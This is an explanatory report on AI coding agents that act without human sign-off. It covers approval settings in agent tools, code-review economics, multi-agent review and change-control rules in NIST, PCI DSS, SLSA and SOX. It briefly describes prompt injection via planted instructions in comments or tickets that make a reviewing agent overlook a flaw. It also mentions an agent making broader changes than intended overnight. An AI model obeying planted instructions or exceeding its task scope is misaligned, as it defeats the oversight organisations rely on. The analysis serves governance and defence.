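# AI agents that act without human sign-off: effects on security review, change control and accountability in software deployment

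## What human sign-off does in software deployment

Software deployment means putting a change in a program's code onto the computers that customers use. Many organisations require human sign-off first, meaning that a named person must approve an action or change before it takes effect. Sign-off is part of change control, the rules for proposing, approving, recording and reversing changes to live systems. One of the oldest of these rules is separation of duties, under which whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it.

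AI agents make this arrangement harder to maintain. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a code repository, and take many steps towards a goal. Earlier coding assistants suggested a line or a function, which a developer then accepted or rejected, so someone looked at the code before it was added. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a platform for building and releasing software, contrasts these assistants with agents, which can write a change, alter the release configuration and push the result, sometimes with no person reviewing the individual steps. An unattended agent is one whose actions take effect without human sign-off, even if someone reads the logs later.

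### One change to a login check

In a hypothetical case, an online shop locks a customer's account for fifteen minutes after five wrong passwords. The shop's phone app sometimes keeps resending an old password after the customer has changed it, which locks out honest customers. Someone files a ticket, and a developer hands it to an AI agent.

The agent reads the code and finds an easy answer, which is to stop counting failed attempts from the phone app. Requests from the app carry a label that identifies them, so the edit is only two lines long. The agent runs some tests and opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that others check before it joins the main code. This starts the deployment pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases software to the systems people use. The tests pass. A reviewer reads and approves the edit, it is merged into the main code,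 and the pipeline releases the new version.

A person may have to approve at three points on this route: the agent's individual action, the merge and the release.

Users can approve an agent's individual actions while it works. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode, no longer the default, that asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In auto mode, a second model checks actions in the user's place. Later versions made it the default for terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI's Codex separates limits on what the agent can technically do from rules on when it must ask. Under the usual preset described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside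 its working folder but asks before it goes outside the folder or onto the network. Those requests go to the user unless a setting sends them to a reviewer agent.

In these settings, neither tool would normally pause over the login edit, because the file is in the working folder. The checks focus on other risks. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from deploying to production, merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or disabling a test that guards a login. It allows the agent to push to the main branch, where Anthropic notes that the repository's own protections still apply. If a team never set up such protections, the two lines could reach its main branch without a pull request.

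The code-hosting service GitHub has a related approval step for its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, by default, automated workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks to allow them, because those workflows may have access to secrets. Administrators can now turn off this requirement.

GitHub applies separation of duties when Copilot's changes are merged. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer who asked for a change may approve it, but that approval does not count towards the number the repository requires, so another reviewer must approve it. Since 1 September 2026, an approval from Copilot's review tool can count, through a preview feature that is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Administrators can limit the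 feature by file path, so the shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but still require a person to approve changes to the login code.

*Where Accountability Lives*, a preprint by Farrag and Saber (2026), compares the documentation of four coding agents with their providers' terms. Two of the tools require a person to act at the merge. The documentation for a third describes an agent that approves changes below a risk threshold someone has configured, and the fourth tool only advises.

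The last sign-off comes at release. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, any one of whom can approve the release. The team can also bar whoever started a deployment from approving it. Until someone approves the release, the release job cannot access the secrets stored for the live system. Administrators can bypass these rules unless the team has disabled that option.

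### What the approval is for

Finding flaws is the obvious purpose of code review, but it takes up less of the process than an outsider might expect. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) summarises a 2013 study at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, who found ten motivations for reviewing code, including finding defects. Farrag and Saber cite the same study's count of 570 review comments, of which 14 per cent concerned defects and 29 per cent improvements to the code. Comment counts probably understate the value of review, since one comment about a hole in a login check can matter as much as fifty about variable names. Farrag and Saber also cite work by McIntosh and colleagues on three software projects, where components whose changes had drawn little reviewer participation had more defects after release.

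Code reviewers are also changing what they look for. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the 322 who answered a question about changes in their own reviewing, 71 per cent agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed.

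Whether the login edit passes review depends largely on what the reviewer is checking for. In an ordinary code review, the reviewer checks whether the change does what the ticket specified, whether the tests cover it, and whether the next developer will be able to follow it. The edit passes because honest customers stop getting locked out and the code is short and clear. In a security review, the reviewer looks for weaknesses an attacker could use, and the same two lines fail badly. The label that marks a request as coming from the phone app is text that the sender supplies, so an attacker can include it and guess passwords against any account in the shop without triggering the lock. If only the ordinary reviewer looks at the edit, it becomes an escaped flaw, a security weakness that passes every check and reaches the live system, even though the reviewer genuinely approved it.

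Sign-off also protects against malicious insiders and stolen accounts. SLSA is a published specification for protecting software against tampering as people build it. At its strictest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons to agree to every change on a protected branch, and it defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised. They may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Their approval covers only the final version, so nobody can add code afterwards. An agent working under its own account is not a trusted person, so the login edit would need two human reviewers if such an agent made it. However, an organisation may give a "trusted robot" a standing exemption, and SLSA's examples include Dependabot, a bot that updates a project's third-party components. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that reviews cover the security-relevant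 properties of the code.

Requiring a second person's sign-off protects against intruders even when the reviewer is only moderately good at finding flaws, because an intruder must also control a second account or fool a second person. This protection fails if the reviewer approves everything, and critics of sign-off say that approval tends to become rubber-stamping.

An approval also leaves a limited record that auditors and investigators can use later. Farrag and Saber write that this record shows that a party with authority performed an action the platform stores as approval, but not what that party understood. They found that GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether the review approved or rejected the change.

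Sign-off also establishes accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a change and has the authority to stop or reverse it. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, observes that in practice the tools' terms of service define accountability for what agents produce. Farrag and Saber summarise his findings as showing that these terms leave the user responsible for correctness, however much of the work the agent did alone. An organisation therefore cannot expect to pass that responsibility to its vendor. Sign-off identifies the person within the organisation who must answer for the change, which the terms do not specify.

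Some practitioners want a firm rule that the responsible person is always a human. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that an agent should not be the "directly responsible individual" for a project, because only humans can take accountability for their actions. Under GitLab's *Guiding Principles*, the company's staff similarly stay responsible for work they delegate to AI. The position becomes awkward when the product does the checking. Farrag and Saber found that the terms of Cursor, another coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, while Cursor's documentation describes a product that performs the evaluation and records it as an approval.

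### Four places to put the person

Organisations can arrange human oversight of an agent in four main ways, and the login edit fares differently under each.

When each action needs approval, the developer confirms every step the agent proposes. She would approve the agent opening some files, making the two-line edit, running the tests and pushing the change. This is a good way to stop a command that deletes a database, but a poor way to catch the forged label, because she judges the edit in passing, before anyone has seen the whole change.

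When approval is required only at merge or release, the agent works without interruption and a person reviews the finished work. Anthropic gives the example of Nuro, a customer whose agents run research tasks overnight and return pull requests for people to review in the morning. The shop's reviewer would see the complete edit next to the ticket and the test results. Of the four arrangements, this one gives the best chance of spotting the hole, provided the reviewer thinks about attackers. The chance is somewhat lower if the only approval comes at release, because a release often bundles many changes and two lines are easy to miss.

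With monitoring and the power to intervene, the change goes live without sign-off while a person watches and can halt it. Harry Rao, chief executive of the software company TestGrid, recommends releasing a change to a small share of traffic first, agreeing beforehand on warning signs such as error rates or failed data checks, and stopping if they appear. He wants these steps in addition to approval, but they also suit this arrangement. The login edit would still look like a success, because lockouts would fall as intended and no errors would appear. Only someone watching the volume of password guesses would see anything wrong.

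Inspection after the fact means a person reads the logs once the change is live. In *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, published by TechRadar, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks describes an agent that repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. without notifying anyone. In the morning, a person reads a summary with links to the logs and the agent's reasoning. The executive calls this "Human-on-the-Loop", which suggests monitoring, but nobody could have intervened at 2 a.m. In his contrasting example, the agent also makes three other changes, broader than intended, and the morning reader misses them because the logs are incomplete. For the shop, the morning log would show a completed ticket and passing tests. A developer who did notice the hole could reverse the edit in minutes, but an attacker would still know any password guessed overnight.

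In the last two arrangements the agent is unattended. An organisation can use different arrangements for different tasks. GitLab suggests setting each of an agent's tools to run freely, wait for a person's approval or stay blocked. Anthropic promotes auto mode as safer than typical manual approval, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

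### Who acted, what led to it, and who answers

Suppose the hole is discovered a month later, after thieves have broken into a few hundred accounts. The shop will want to know which account made the change (attribution) and what led to it (provenance): the text of the ticket, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the approvals it received. Accountability is separate, because the shop could have a complete log of both and still have nobody responsible for answering for the change.

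Writers use "attribution" and "provenance" loosely. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) extends attribution to cover the link between an agent's behaviour and the operator responsible for it, and SLSA's "source provenance" includes the identity of the contributors. The narrower senses are useful because either kind of record can fail without the other. OpenAI describes a case from its own security work in which an alert on an employee's machine shows that Codex did something unusual. To work out why, the security team needs Codex's logs of the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions. A contributor to IT Brief UK reports the opposite failure in regulated companies where agents act under a shared service token and nobody can tell an agent's changes from a person's.

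*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) claims that no current agent framework produces the provenance needed to assign responsibility when harm occurs. This claim seems too strong for a simple case like the login edit, where logs of the kind OpenAI describes would supply much of that provenance. It is more plausible when several agents pass work to one another.

The hard case is an agent that works under a developer's own credentials. She starts it in her terminal, it uses her access to the repository, and the pull request appears under her name. The record identifies the right account but is misleading about who wrote the change. GitHub's rule that the requester's approval does not count depends on Copilot having its own identity, and this agent has none. If a colleague approves the edit, it satisfies SLSA's two-person requirement on paper, since the uploader and the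 reviewer are different trusted persons, but if the developer never opened the edit, only one person has read it.

Borrowed credentials also increase the damage a planted instruction can do. Someone who can write in the shop's tickets could hide a command there for the agent, which would carry it out with all the developer's permissions. Rao therefore advises giving each agent a separate machine identity, with access only to what the task needs and credentials that expire when the task ends. GitLab proposes a "composite identity", which ties each agent action to the human who requested it and requires both to have permission. Either approach would fix attribution, and the composite identity also identifies a responsible human. Recording provenance takes separate work. Claude Code, for instance, stores session transcripts under the user's home directory by default, so unless the company collects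 logs centrally, the explanation for the login edit may exist only on one laptop.

Everyone involved remains accountable when the agent uses the developer's account. The developer chose to delegate the ticket, the provider's terms leave responsibility for the output with the customer, and she can still reverse the change. But she would have difficulty explaining it, because the repository names her as the author of two lines she may never have seen.

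## The arguments for and against requiring a person to approve agents' changes

A developer who approves two lines without reading them has complied with the approval rule but checked nothing. One response is to make her read them. Another is to drop the rule. In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), the software-engineering researcher Monperrus argues that coding agents are now good enough for organisations to stop requiring a person to inspect most changes before merging.

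### The case for dropping the requirement

One of his three main premises is that agents can do everything review is for, faster and at lower cost. He takes four goals of review from earlier research: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge within a team, and keeping everyone aware of how the code is changing. For defects, he cites studies in which models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained reviewers. He adds that an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, whereas a person reads only the changed lines. Formatters and similar tools already handle many questions of style, and agents can write explanations and update documentation at every merge. He lists team awareness among the goals that agents meet but offers no separate argument for it.

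He also argues that human review of agents' code gives little assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing errors that a reviewer will not see in the diff. The tests pass and careful review is exhausting, so the reviewer approves the change.

The remaining premise is that human review does not scale, because agents multiply the number of changes while reviewers have the same hours. Monperrus adds that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working time reviewing code, and that they have fewer flaws left to find as agents catch more.

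He would therefore have an independent agent review what the first agent wrote. People would step in when the agents report uncertainty or when a change crosses a set risk threshold. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that nobody has given to an agent. Ordinary features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring would need only an agent's approval.

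Monperrus argues from existing studies and acknowledges that he runs no experiment. The two studies he relies on most for the quality of automated review date from 2022 and 2023. They may well understate what current agents can do, but they cannot establish that current agents have passed the threshold he describes.

His exceptions are also hard to reconcile with his claim about assurance. If people cannot find the errors in agents' code, it is unclear why they should be trusted with the most dangerous changes. His best answer is probably that a reviewer with five changes to read will do better than one with fifty. But he would then be attributing the problem to workload, which an organisation can alter, and conceding that people can review agents' code when they have time.

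### The review queue

The claim about scale is the easiest to check because part of it is arithmetic. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an executive at the software company Gearset imagines a team that normally produces ten changes for review but produces 40 with agents. He points out that the team may only have moved the queue to the review stage.

Suppose this team can review 12 changes a day. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the mean time from opening a change to finishing its review is

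1 / (reviews per day − changes per day).

For a team that can review 12 changes a day, the delay at 10 changes a day is 1/(12 − 10), or half a day. It rises to a full day at 11 changes and two days at 11.5, so delays become a serious problem well before the team is overloaded. At 40 changes a day the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing by 28 changes a day. After twenty working days it reaches 560 changes, which is about 47 days of reviewing. Alternatively, the reviewers can keep up by giving each change 30 per cent of its former time. If 12 reviews used to fill eight hours, that cuts each one from 40 minutes to 12.

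These numbers support Monperrus's argument only if review capacity stays fixed. To bring the wait back to half a day at 40 changes a day, the team would need to be able to review 42 a day, three and a half times as many as before. Monperrus puts review at 10 to 15 per cent of working time, so it would rise to between 35 and 53 per cent. Developers whose agents write most of the code have time for this, even though it is a large share of their day.

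Requiring people to approve agents' changes may wear them down. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to label a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about review, then built a causal theory from them by hand. In their theory, spending more of the day on review makes developers less motivated to do it well. One developer in the sample finds a few hours of reading agents' code more draining than spending twice as long writing code. The theory reflects what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as untested.

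A team could also cap the number of changes its agents open. This gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive, but that may be acceptable for code that handles logins or payments. Finster, in *Is Code Review Dead?*, sees only two real options, to stop using agents to write code or to engineer a way of checking it, and prefers the second. He favours tests for business logic and conventional tools for fixed rules, since an agent is an expensive way to execute a rule.

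### Rubber-stamping and escaped flaws

Rubber-stamping means approving a change without an examination that could have led to refusal. Agarwal and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A long queue makes reviewers skim. Agents' code tends to look clean and idiomatic, which makes reviewers less wary. And because no human author decided what the code should do, the reviewer has to work out its purpose before she can judge whether it achieves it. The Extreme Networks executive writing in TechRadar adds that a good record increases the risk, since people who watch a system succeed stop expecting to intervene.

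Some people who accept this diagnosis would still keep the approval. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) draws on philosophical work to distinguish approving a pull request from controlling it. It proposes limiting agents' pull requests to a size one reviewer can read and adding a second reviewer for some kinds of change. Nobody has tested these proposals with software teams. A size limit would not have helped the online shop, because the whole edit was two lines long.

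Even a poor check may stop something, and a short formula shows how much depends on it:

escaped flaws = flawed changes × (1 − automated catch rate) × (1 − human catch rate on what remains).

This illustrative example assumes that 50 of 1,000 changes have a security flaw. It also assumes that careful reviewers find 40 per cent of the flaws that reach them, while rushed reviewers find 10 per cent.

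| Automated checks catch | Human reviewers | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 20 |
| 60% | careful | 12 |
| 60% | rushed | 18 |
| 85% | none | 7.5 |
| 85% | careful | 4.5 |
| 85% | rushed | 6.75 |

When automation catches 60 per cent of flaws, careful reviewers stop another eight and rushed reviewers another two, so rubber-stamping removes most of the benefit of review in this example. Automation that catches 85 per cent stops more flaws without reviewers than 60 per cent automation does with either group. Before removing reviewers, the team would have to raise its automated catch rate from 60 to 76 per cent to match careful review, or to 64 per cent to match rushed review. The soundest part of Monperrus's case is that a team that already rubber-stamps changes gives up little by removing reviewers.

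Still, a team with good automation can keep its reviewers as well, and the table shows that fewer flaws escape when it does. But as automation improves, reviewers spend more time for each flaw they stop. At 40 minutes each, 1,000 careful reviews take about 667 hours. That is 83 hours for each flaw stopped when automation catches 60 per cent, and 222 hours when it catches 85 per cent. This is far too long to spend finding a misaligned button, but it might be worthwhile for the hole in the shop's login check, which exposed every customer's account.

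The human catch rate in the formula applies only to flaws that the automated checks have missed. A reviewer adds almost nothing by spotting flaws that a scanner also finds, but she adds a great deal if she knows that the phone app's label can be forged, even if she misses most other flaws. Testing reviewers on a random selection of flaws could therefore produce an estimate of the catch rate that is too high or too low.

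The formula also measures the flaws let through per change, whereas an attacker cares how many flaws the live system contains. At 10 changes a day with careful review, the shop lets through 12 flaws in 100 days. With no reviewers and automation that catches 85 per cent of flaws, each change is checked better, but the shop makes 40 changes a day, so it lets through 30 flaws in the same period and is less safe.

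### Whether an agent can stand in for the reviewer

Monperrus's evidence that agents can take over comes partly from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. He reports that the best systems went from resolving under 2 per cent of these issues to over 70 per cent in about two years. SWE-bench tests code repair, and a repair counts as successful when the project's tests pass, though the shop's login edit also passed its tests.

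His comparison between agents and trained reviewers has a different weakness, because he also cites work at Microsoft concluding that code reviews do not find deep bugs. If that is right, an agent could comment about as well as a human reviewer and still miss those bugs.

People who use these tools disagree less about whether agents can read code line by line than about the rest of the reviewer's job. The engineer jbohnslav, in *code review in the age of agents*, thinks agents inspect lines more carefully than any busy colleague will, and wants people to check the architecture and look for proof that the code works. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts that agents have displaced the person who reads a diff for defects, but denies that this ends review. Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review?*, objects, citing a benchmark on which current review agents handled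 only about 40 per cent of tasks. He also reports that the agents often considered different things from the human reviewers. An organisation that replaces human reviewers with agents may therefore miss some problems that only people would have caught.

Monperrus replies that reviewers seldom judge architecture in a pull request anyway, and that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews are a better place for it. This seems fair for large decisions, but it works less well for small ones that nobody thought to put in a design document, such as treating a label in a request as proof of where the request came from.

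His four goals also leave out protection against insiders and stolen accounts, which a second person's approval provides. In *party of one for code review*, the programmer Beck recalls that the case for review grew stronger with open source because maintainers could not trust strangers to keep the system working. A reviewing agent might offer the same protection, as long as an intruder cannot control or fool it.

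Monperrus concedes that the reviewing agent could be fooled. Someone could plant an instruction in a comment or variable name telling the agent to overlook a flaw, a technique known as prompt injection. He says that no defence fully solves the problem and advises organisations to treat it as a serious threat.

### Shared blind spots and several reviewers

If a model wrote the login edit on the mistaken assumption that the phone app's label was trustworthy, a reviewing agent built on the same model may make the same assumption and miss the flaw. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and proposes using models specialised in security for the security sign-off. To reduce missed defects in general, he suggests requiring several independent agents, perhaps based on different models and prompts, to all agree before a change goes through. He also suggests training reviewing agents to abstain when unsure.

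Adding reviewers helps less the more often they miss the same flaws. If three agents each catch 60 per cent of 50 flaws and their misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so about 3 flaws go undetected. If the agents have identical blind spots, 20 go undetected, the same number as with one agent.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more in their errors. Better models may therefore not solve the problem by themselves. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Groups of three solutions achieved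 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have brought, and groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30%.

In a closely related experiment, reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) took 48 working programs that agents had written to one specification and ran them all on the same million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, mostly because many agents had made the same mistake in geometry. Taking the majority vote of three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that accounted for over half of all the individual failures, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

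Both experiments combined programs, so they apply to reviewers only by analogy. Requiring every reviewer to agree is also stricter than a majority vote, since one agent that spots a flaw can block the change. As a rough estimate, if three reviewing agents achieved the same 0.43 of the possible gain, together they would miss about 13 of the 50 flaws (26 per cent). That is far fewer than one agent would miss, and close to the 12 that escaped one automated check followed by careful human review.

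Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, addresses the question more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of which were code. A review by the model that had produced the work, in a fresh session, and a review by a different model together found 56.7 per cent of the errors. Two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. Song could not fully verify the records of the original model's reviews. The experiment also casts doubt on Monperrus's description of agents' reviews as deterministic, because separate sessions with the same model shared only about half of their findings.

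Using a reviewer model from another company does not ensure a good review either. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model review and correct another's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Corrections by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed from 71.6 to 89.7 per cent. When GPT-5.5 corrected Claude's solutions, the share that passed fell from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent because GPT-5.5 broke programs that had worked.

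Requiring unanimous approval also increases false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to over-criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If each of three agents independently objects to 10 per cent of sound changes, together they hold up 27 per cent. At 40 changes a day that is about ten sound changes, and if people have to settle each objection, this uses most of the team's capacity of 12. The number would be lower if the agents tended to make the same errors, but shared errors also let flaws through.

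### Who understands the code, and who answers for it

When a reviewer reads a change attentively, a second person learns how it works. Without that, Agarwal and colleagues say, a team builds up comprehension debt, a growing body of code that nobody on the team understands. They theorize that this debt leads to more of it, because people who do not understand the code review the next change less well. jbohnslav makes the more practical argument that Claude Code will go down at some point, and someone on the team will need a mental model of the code.

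Monperrus replies that agents can explain any change on demand, in more depth than a hurried senior colleague would. He grants that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Explanations on demand help only people who think to ask, and the shop's staff had no reason to ask about a login edit that seemed to work. But approving a change without reading it doesn't build understanding either. A team worried about comprehension could set aside time to study important code after the merge instead of delaying every change.

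Accountability is harder to delegate. Monperrus acknowledges that if an automated approval leads to harm, there may be no named person who made the decision. He answers that organisations can govern reviewing agents as they govern other automated checks, and send uncertain or high-risk changes to a person. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine suggests giving every agent a named owner with the authority to restrict or suspend it. That owner could be meaningfully accountable if she could also reverse the agent's changes. But she would be answering for a policy that let through thousands of changes, and she might know nothing about the one that failed.

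Requiring human sign-off does not remove the difficulty of assigning liability. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which agents review code but only people may authorise the merge. It warns that if an agent writes a confident but misleading security report and a trusting developer approves the change, it becomes hard to say who is liable. The developer's name is on the record, as the rule intended, but whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether she had the time and information to refuse.

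### Approval scaled to risk

Matching the amount of human review to the possible harm is a widely supported middle course between approving every change and approving none. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) finds review prioritised by risk in 14 of the documents it surveys, where the most frequently named problem is reviewers' limited capacity. The Infosecurity Magazine piece calls for human approval of actions that touch sensitive data, and for stricter thresholds, simulations or staged execution when reversal can't be guaranteed. It also says the approver must have enough context, proper authority and a realistic chance to stop the action. Agarwal and colleagues' theory predicts that a policy of this kind shortens delays, while a blanket rule lengthens them.

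The difficulty is that someone or something has to classify the risk first. The login edit was a two-line bug fix, and bug fixes are on Monperrus's list of changes that an agent may approve, but it also changed the code that protects every account in the shop. A rule based on the size of the change or the type of ticket would have let an agent approve it, while a rule based on file path might have sent it to a person if somebody had listed that file as sensitive.

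Meta has built a detailed version of this policy. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes merge without human review. RADAR excludes code subject to financial-reporting rules. For most agents' changes, a statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a set level of risk continue. Next, a language model reads the code and must reach a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Approved changes from agents merge after a delay, during which a reviewer can still reject them.

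Adams and colleagues report far fewer incidents among the changes RADAR handled than among the rest. But RADAR picks changes that look safe, so the difference cannot show how well human reviewers would have done with the same changes.

One example target for the risk score is to flag 10 per cent of changes and catch 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. In the earlier team, people would then review 4 of the 40 daily changes. If they can review 12 a day, the mean wait falls to an eighth of a day, and the queue no longer gives them a reason to hurry.

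The result is less clear for security flaws. This example assumes that the score works as well for flaws as for incidents, which is generous, because a flaw can go unnoticed for months without causing an incident. Of 1,000 changes, people review 100, which contain 30 of the 50 flaws. The other 20 flaws are in the 900 changes that nobody reads. If automation stops 60 per cent of the flaws in each group, 12 reach the reviewers and 8 go live. If careful reviewers catch 40 per cent of those 12, about 15 flaws escape in total. That is fewer than with rushed review of everything (18) but more than with careful review of everything (12). To get down to 12, the reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of the flaws that reach them. They might manage it with three times as long for each change, but more time does not guarantee a better review.

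An attacker who knows the classification rules can also try to get a harmful change classified as low-risk, for example by splitting it into several that look harmless. The classifier is therefore part of the security boundary, and changes to it deserve at least as much scrutiny as changes to the code it classifies.

### What would have to be measured

Much of this dispute is about numbers that the participants assume. The most important are the share of security flaws that automated reviewers miss and the share of those that human reviewers then catch at a realistic workload. If people catch almost none, Monperrus is right about routine changes. If they catch a third or more, removing human review would require a large improvement in automation to compensate. Measurements of ordinary bugs can't replace these numbers, because a change can work as requested and still contain a security flaw,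 as the login edit did.

His reply about several reviewing agents should be judged by how often they all miss the same flaw and how often they block sound code. Approval scaled to risk should be judged by the share of serious flaws that end up in the low-risk group. These rates need to be read alongside the number of changes and the harm a missed flaw can do before someone reverses the change. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, notes that review is a different problem for someone who codes alone and has no users than for a team that maintains a decade-old application. The same catch rates could therefore justify different rules for the two.

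Catch rates do not determine whether a named person should be accountable for a change. Monperrus himself keeps human approval where the law requires it.

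## What standards and laws require when an agent makes the change

Few laws or standards explicitly require a human to approve each software change. Many refer to "individuals", "management" or "authorized parties", terms that caused no difficulty when people approved every change. Whether an agent may approve a change therefore depends on whether the rule applies to the organisation and how the organisation interprets those terms.

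### Controls for US government systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies must apply controls from it, and some also bind outsiders. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standard* (2023) covers contractors and external service providers as well as staff. Companies that sell cloud services to the government meet the same controls through the FedRAMP authorisation programme. The catalogue is optional for most other companies.

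CM-3, the main control on changes in NIST 800-53, requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them with explicit consideration of security and privacy, and keep records. The wording in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* does not require a person to make the decision, and it lets the organisation determine which types of change are subject to the control. FedRAMP applies CM-3 to its Classes C and D, which carry more controls than Class B. In both, the body that oversees changes must include security and privacy representatives. This brings people into change control, but the body could write a policy that lets agents approve changes and never review an individual change itself. NIST's notes, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, mention boards that review and approve proposed changes, but only as examples.

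Dual authorisation, numbered CM-5(4), requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement a change. Under the NIST notes copied in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both need the expertise to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it. An agent might have the expertise, but it cannot be held accountable. However, FedRAMP does not list dual authorisation for any class, so a cloud company can meet the programme's requirements without it.

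The catalogue's separation-of-duties control, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify which duties need separating and to set people's access accordingly. It does not specifically require every organisation to separate writing code from approving it.

Some of the other controls constrain an unattended agent more than the approval rule does. In all three classes, the organisation must analyse a change's effect on security before making it, and in Class D it must do so in a separate test environment. Classes C and D must keep earlier configurations so they can roll back. Class D services must also record which individuals are accountable for administering each component. A Class D company might let an agent approve a change, but a person would still be accountable for the component the agent changed.

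### Payment cards, source code and company accounts

Card companies and banks contractually require businesses that handle card data to follow PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. The current version, 4.0.1, neither added nor deleted requirements, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. Businesses must review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release, by hand or with automated tools.

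Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual code reviews. As copied in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, it requires a reviewer who did not write the code and knows secure coding and review techniques. Management must then review and approve the change before release. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, the approver need not be a manager in the ordinary sense, but must have formal accountability for release control and be neither the author nor the reviewer.

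This creates an odd incentive to leave code review to agents. If an engineer reviews a change, a second person must approve it, but a business whose agents do all the reviewing can argue that 6.2.3.1 never applies. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, which follows an older version of the standard, avoids this problem by requiring management to approve the results whether the review is manual or automatic.

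The business still needs approval, because a separate requirement, 6.5.1, covers every change to a live system that handles card data. It requires a record of the security impact, testing, a way to return to a secure state, and documented approval by "authorized parties". Whether an agent can be an authorised party is debatable. The stated purpose of the code-review rule, which WithPCI also copies, refers to formal sign-off by management, which suggests that its drafters had a person in mind.

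SLSA is more explicit, since the two trusted persons at its strictest level must be human. It is a voluntary specification, although a customer could make it a condition of a contract. It has a narrow exemption for a "trusted robot", which it describes as automation that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and code nobody can influence single-handedly. A bot that updates components from a fixed list could meet that description. A coding agent is less likely to qualify, because one person may be able to change what it does by planting an instruction in a ticket, without touching its code.

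The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and an outside auditor must also examine those controls at larger companies. The controls include those on changes to any program that calculates revenue. An auditor typically samples the year's changes and looks for proof that someone authorised, tested and approved each one before release. The auditor also checks whether developers could release their own code.

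Neither the Act nor AS 2201, the US auditing standard for these examinations, requires human approval of every change. AS 2201 does require the auditor to determine whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to perform it effectively. It also treats automated controls as generally less risky than manual ones. A reviewing agent fits neither category well, because it is not a person and Song's results suggest that it lacks the consistency that makes ordinary automation easy to test. An auditor who saw the agent approve one change correctly would learn little about whether it would review the next one correctly.

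### Official guidance on agents

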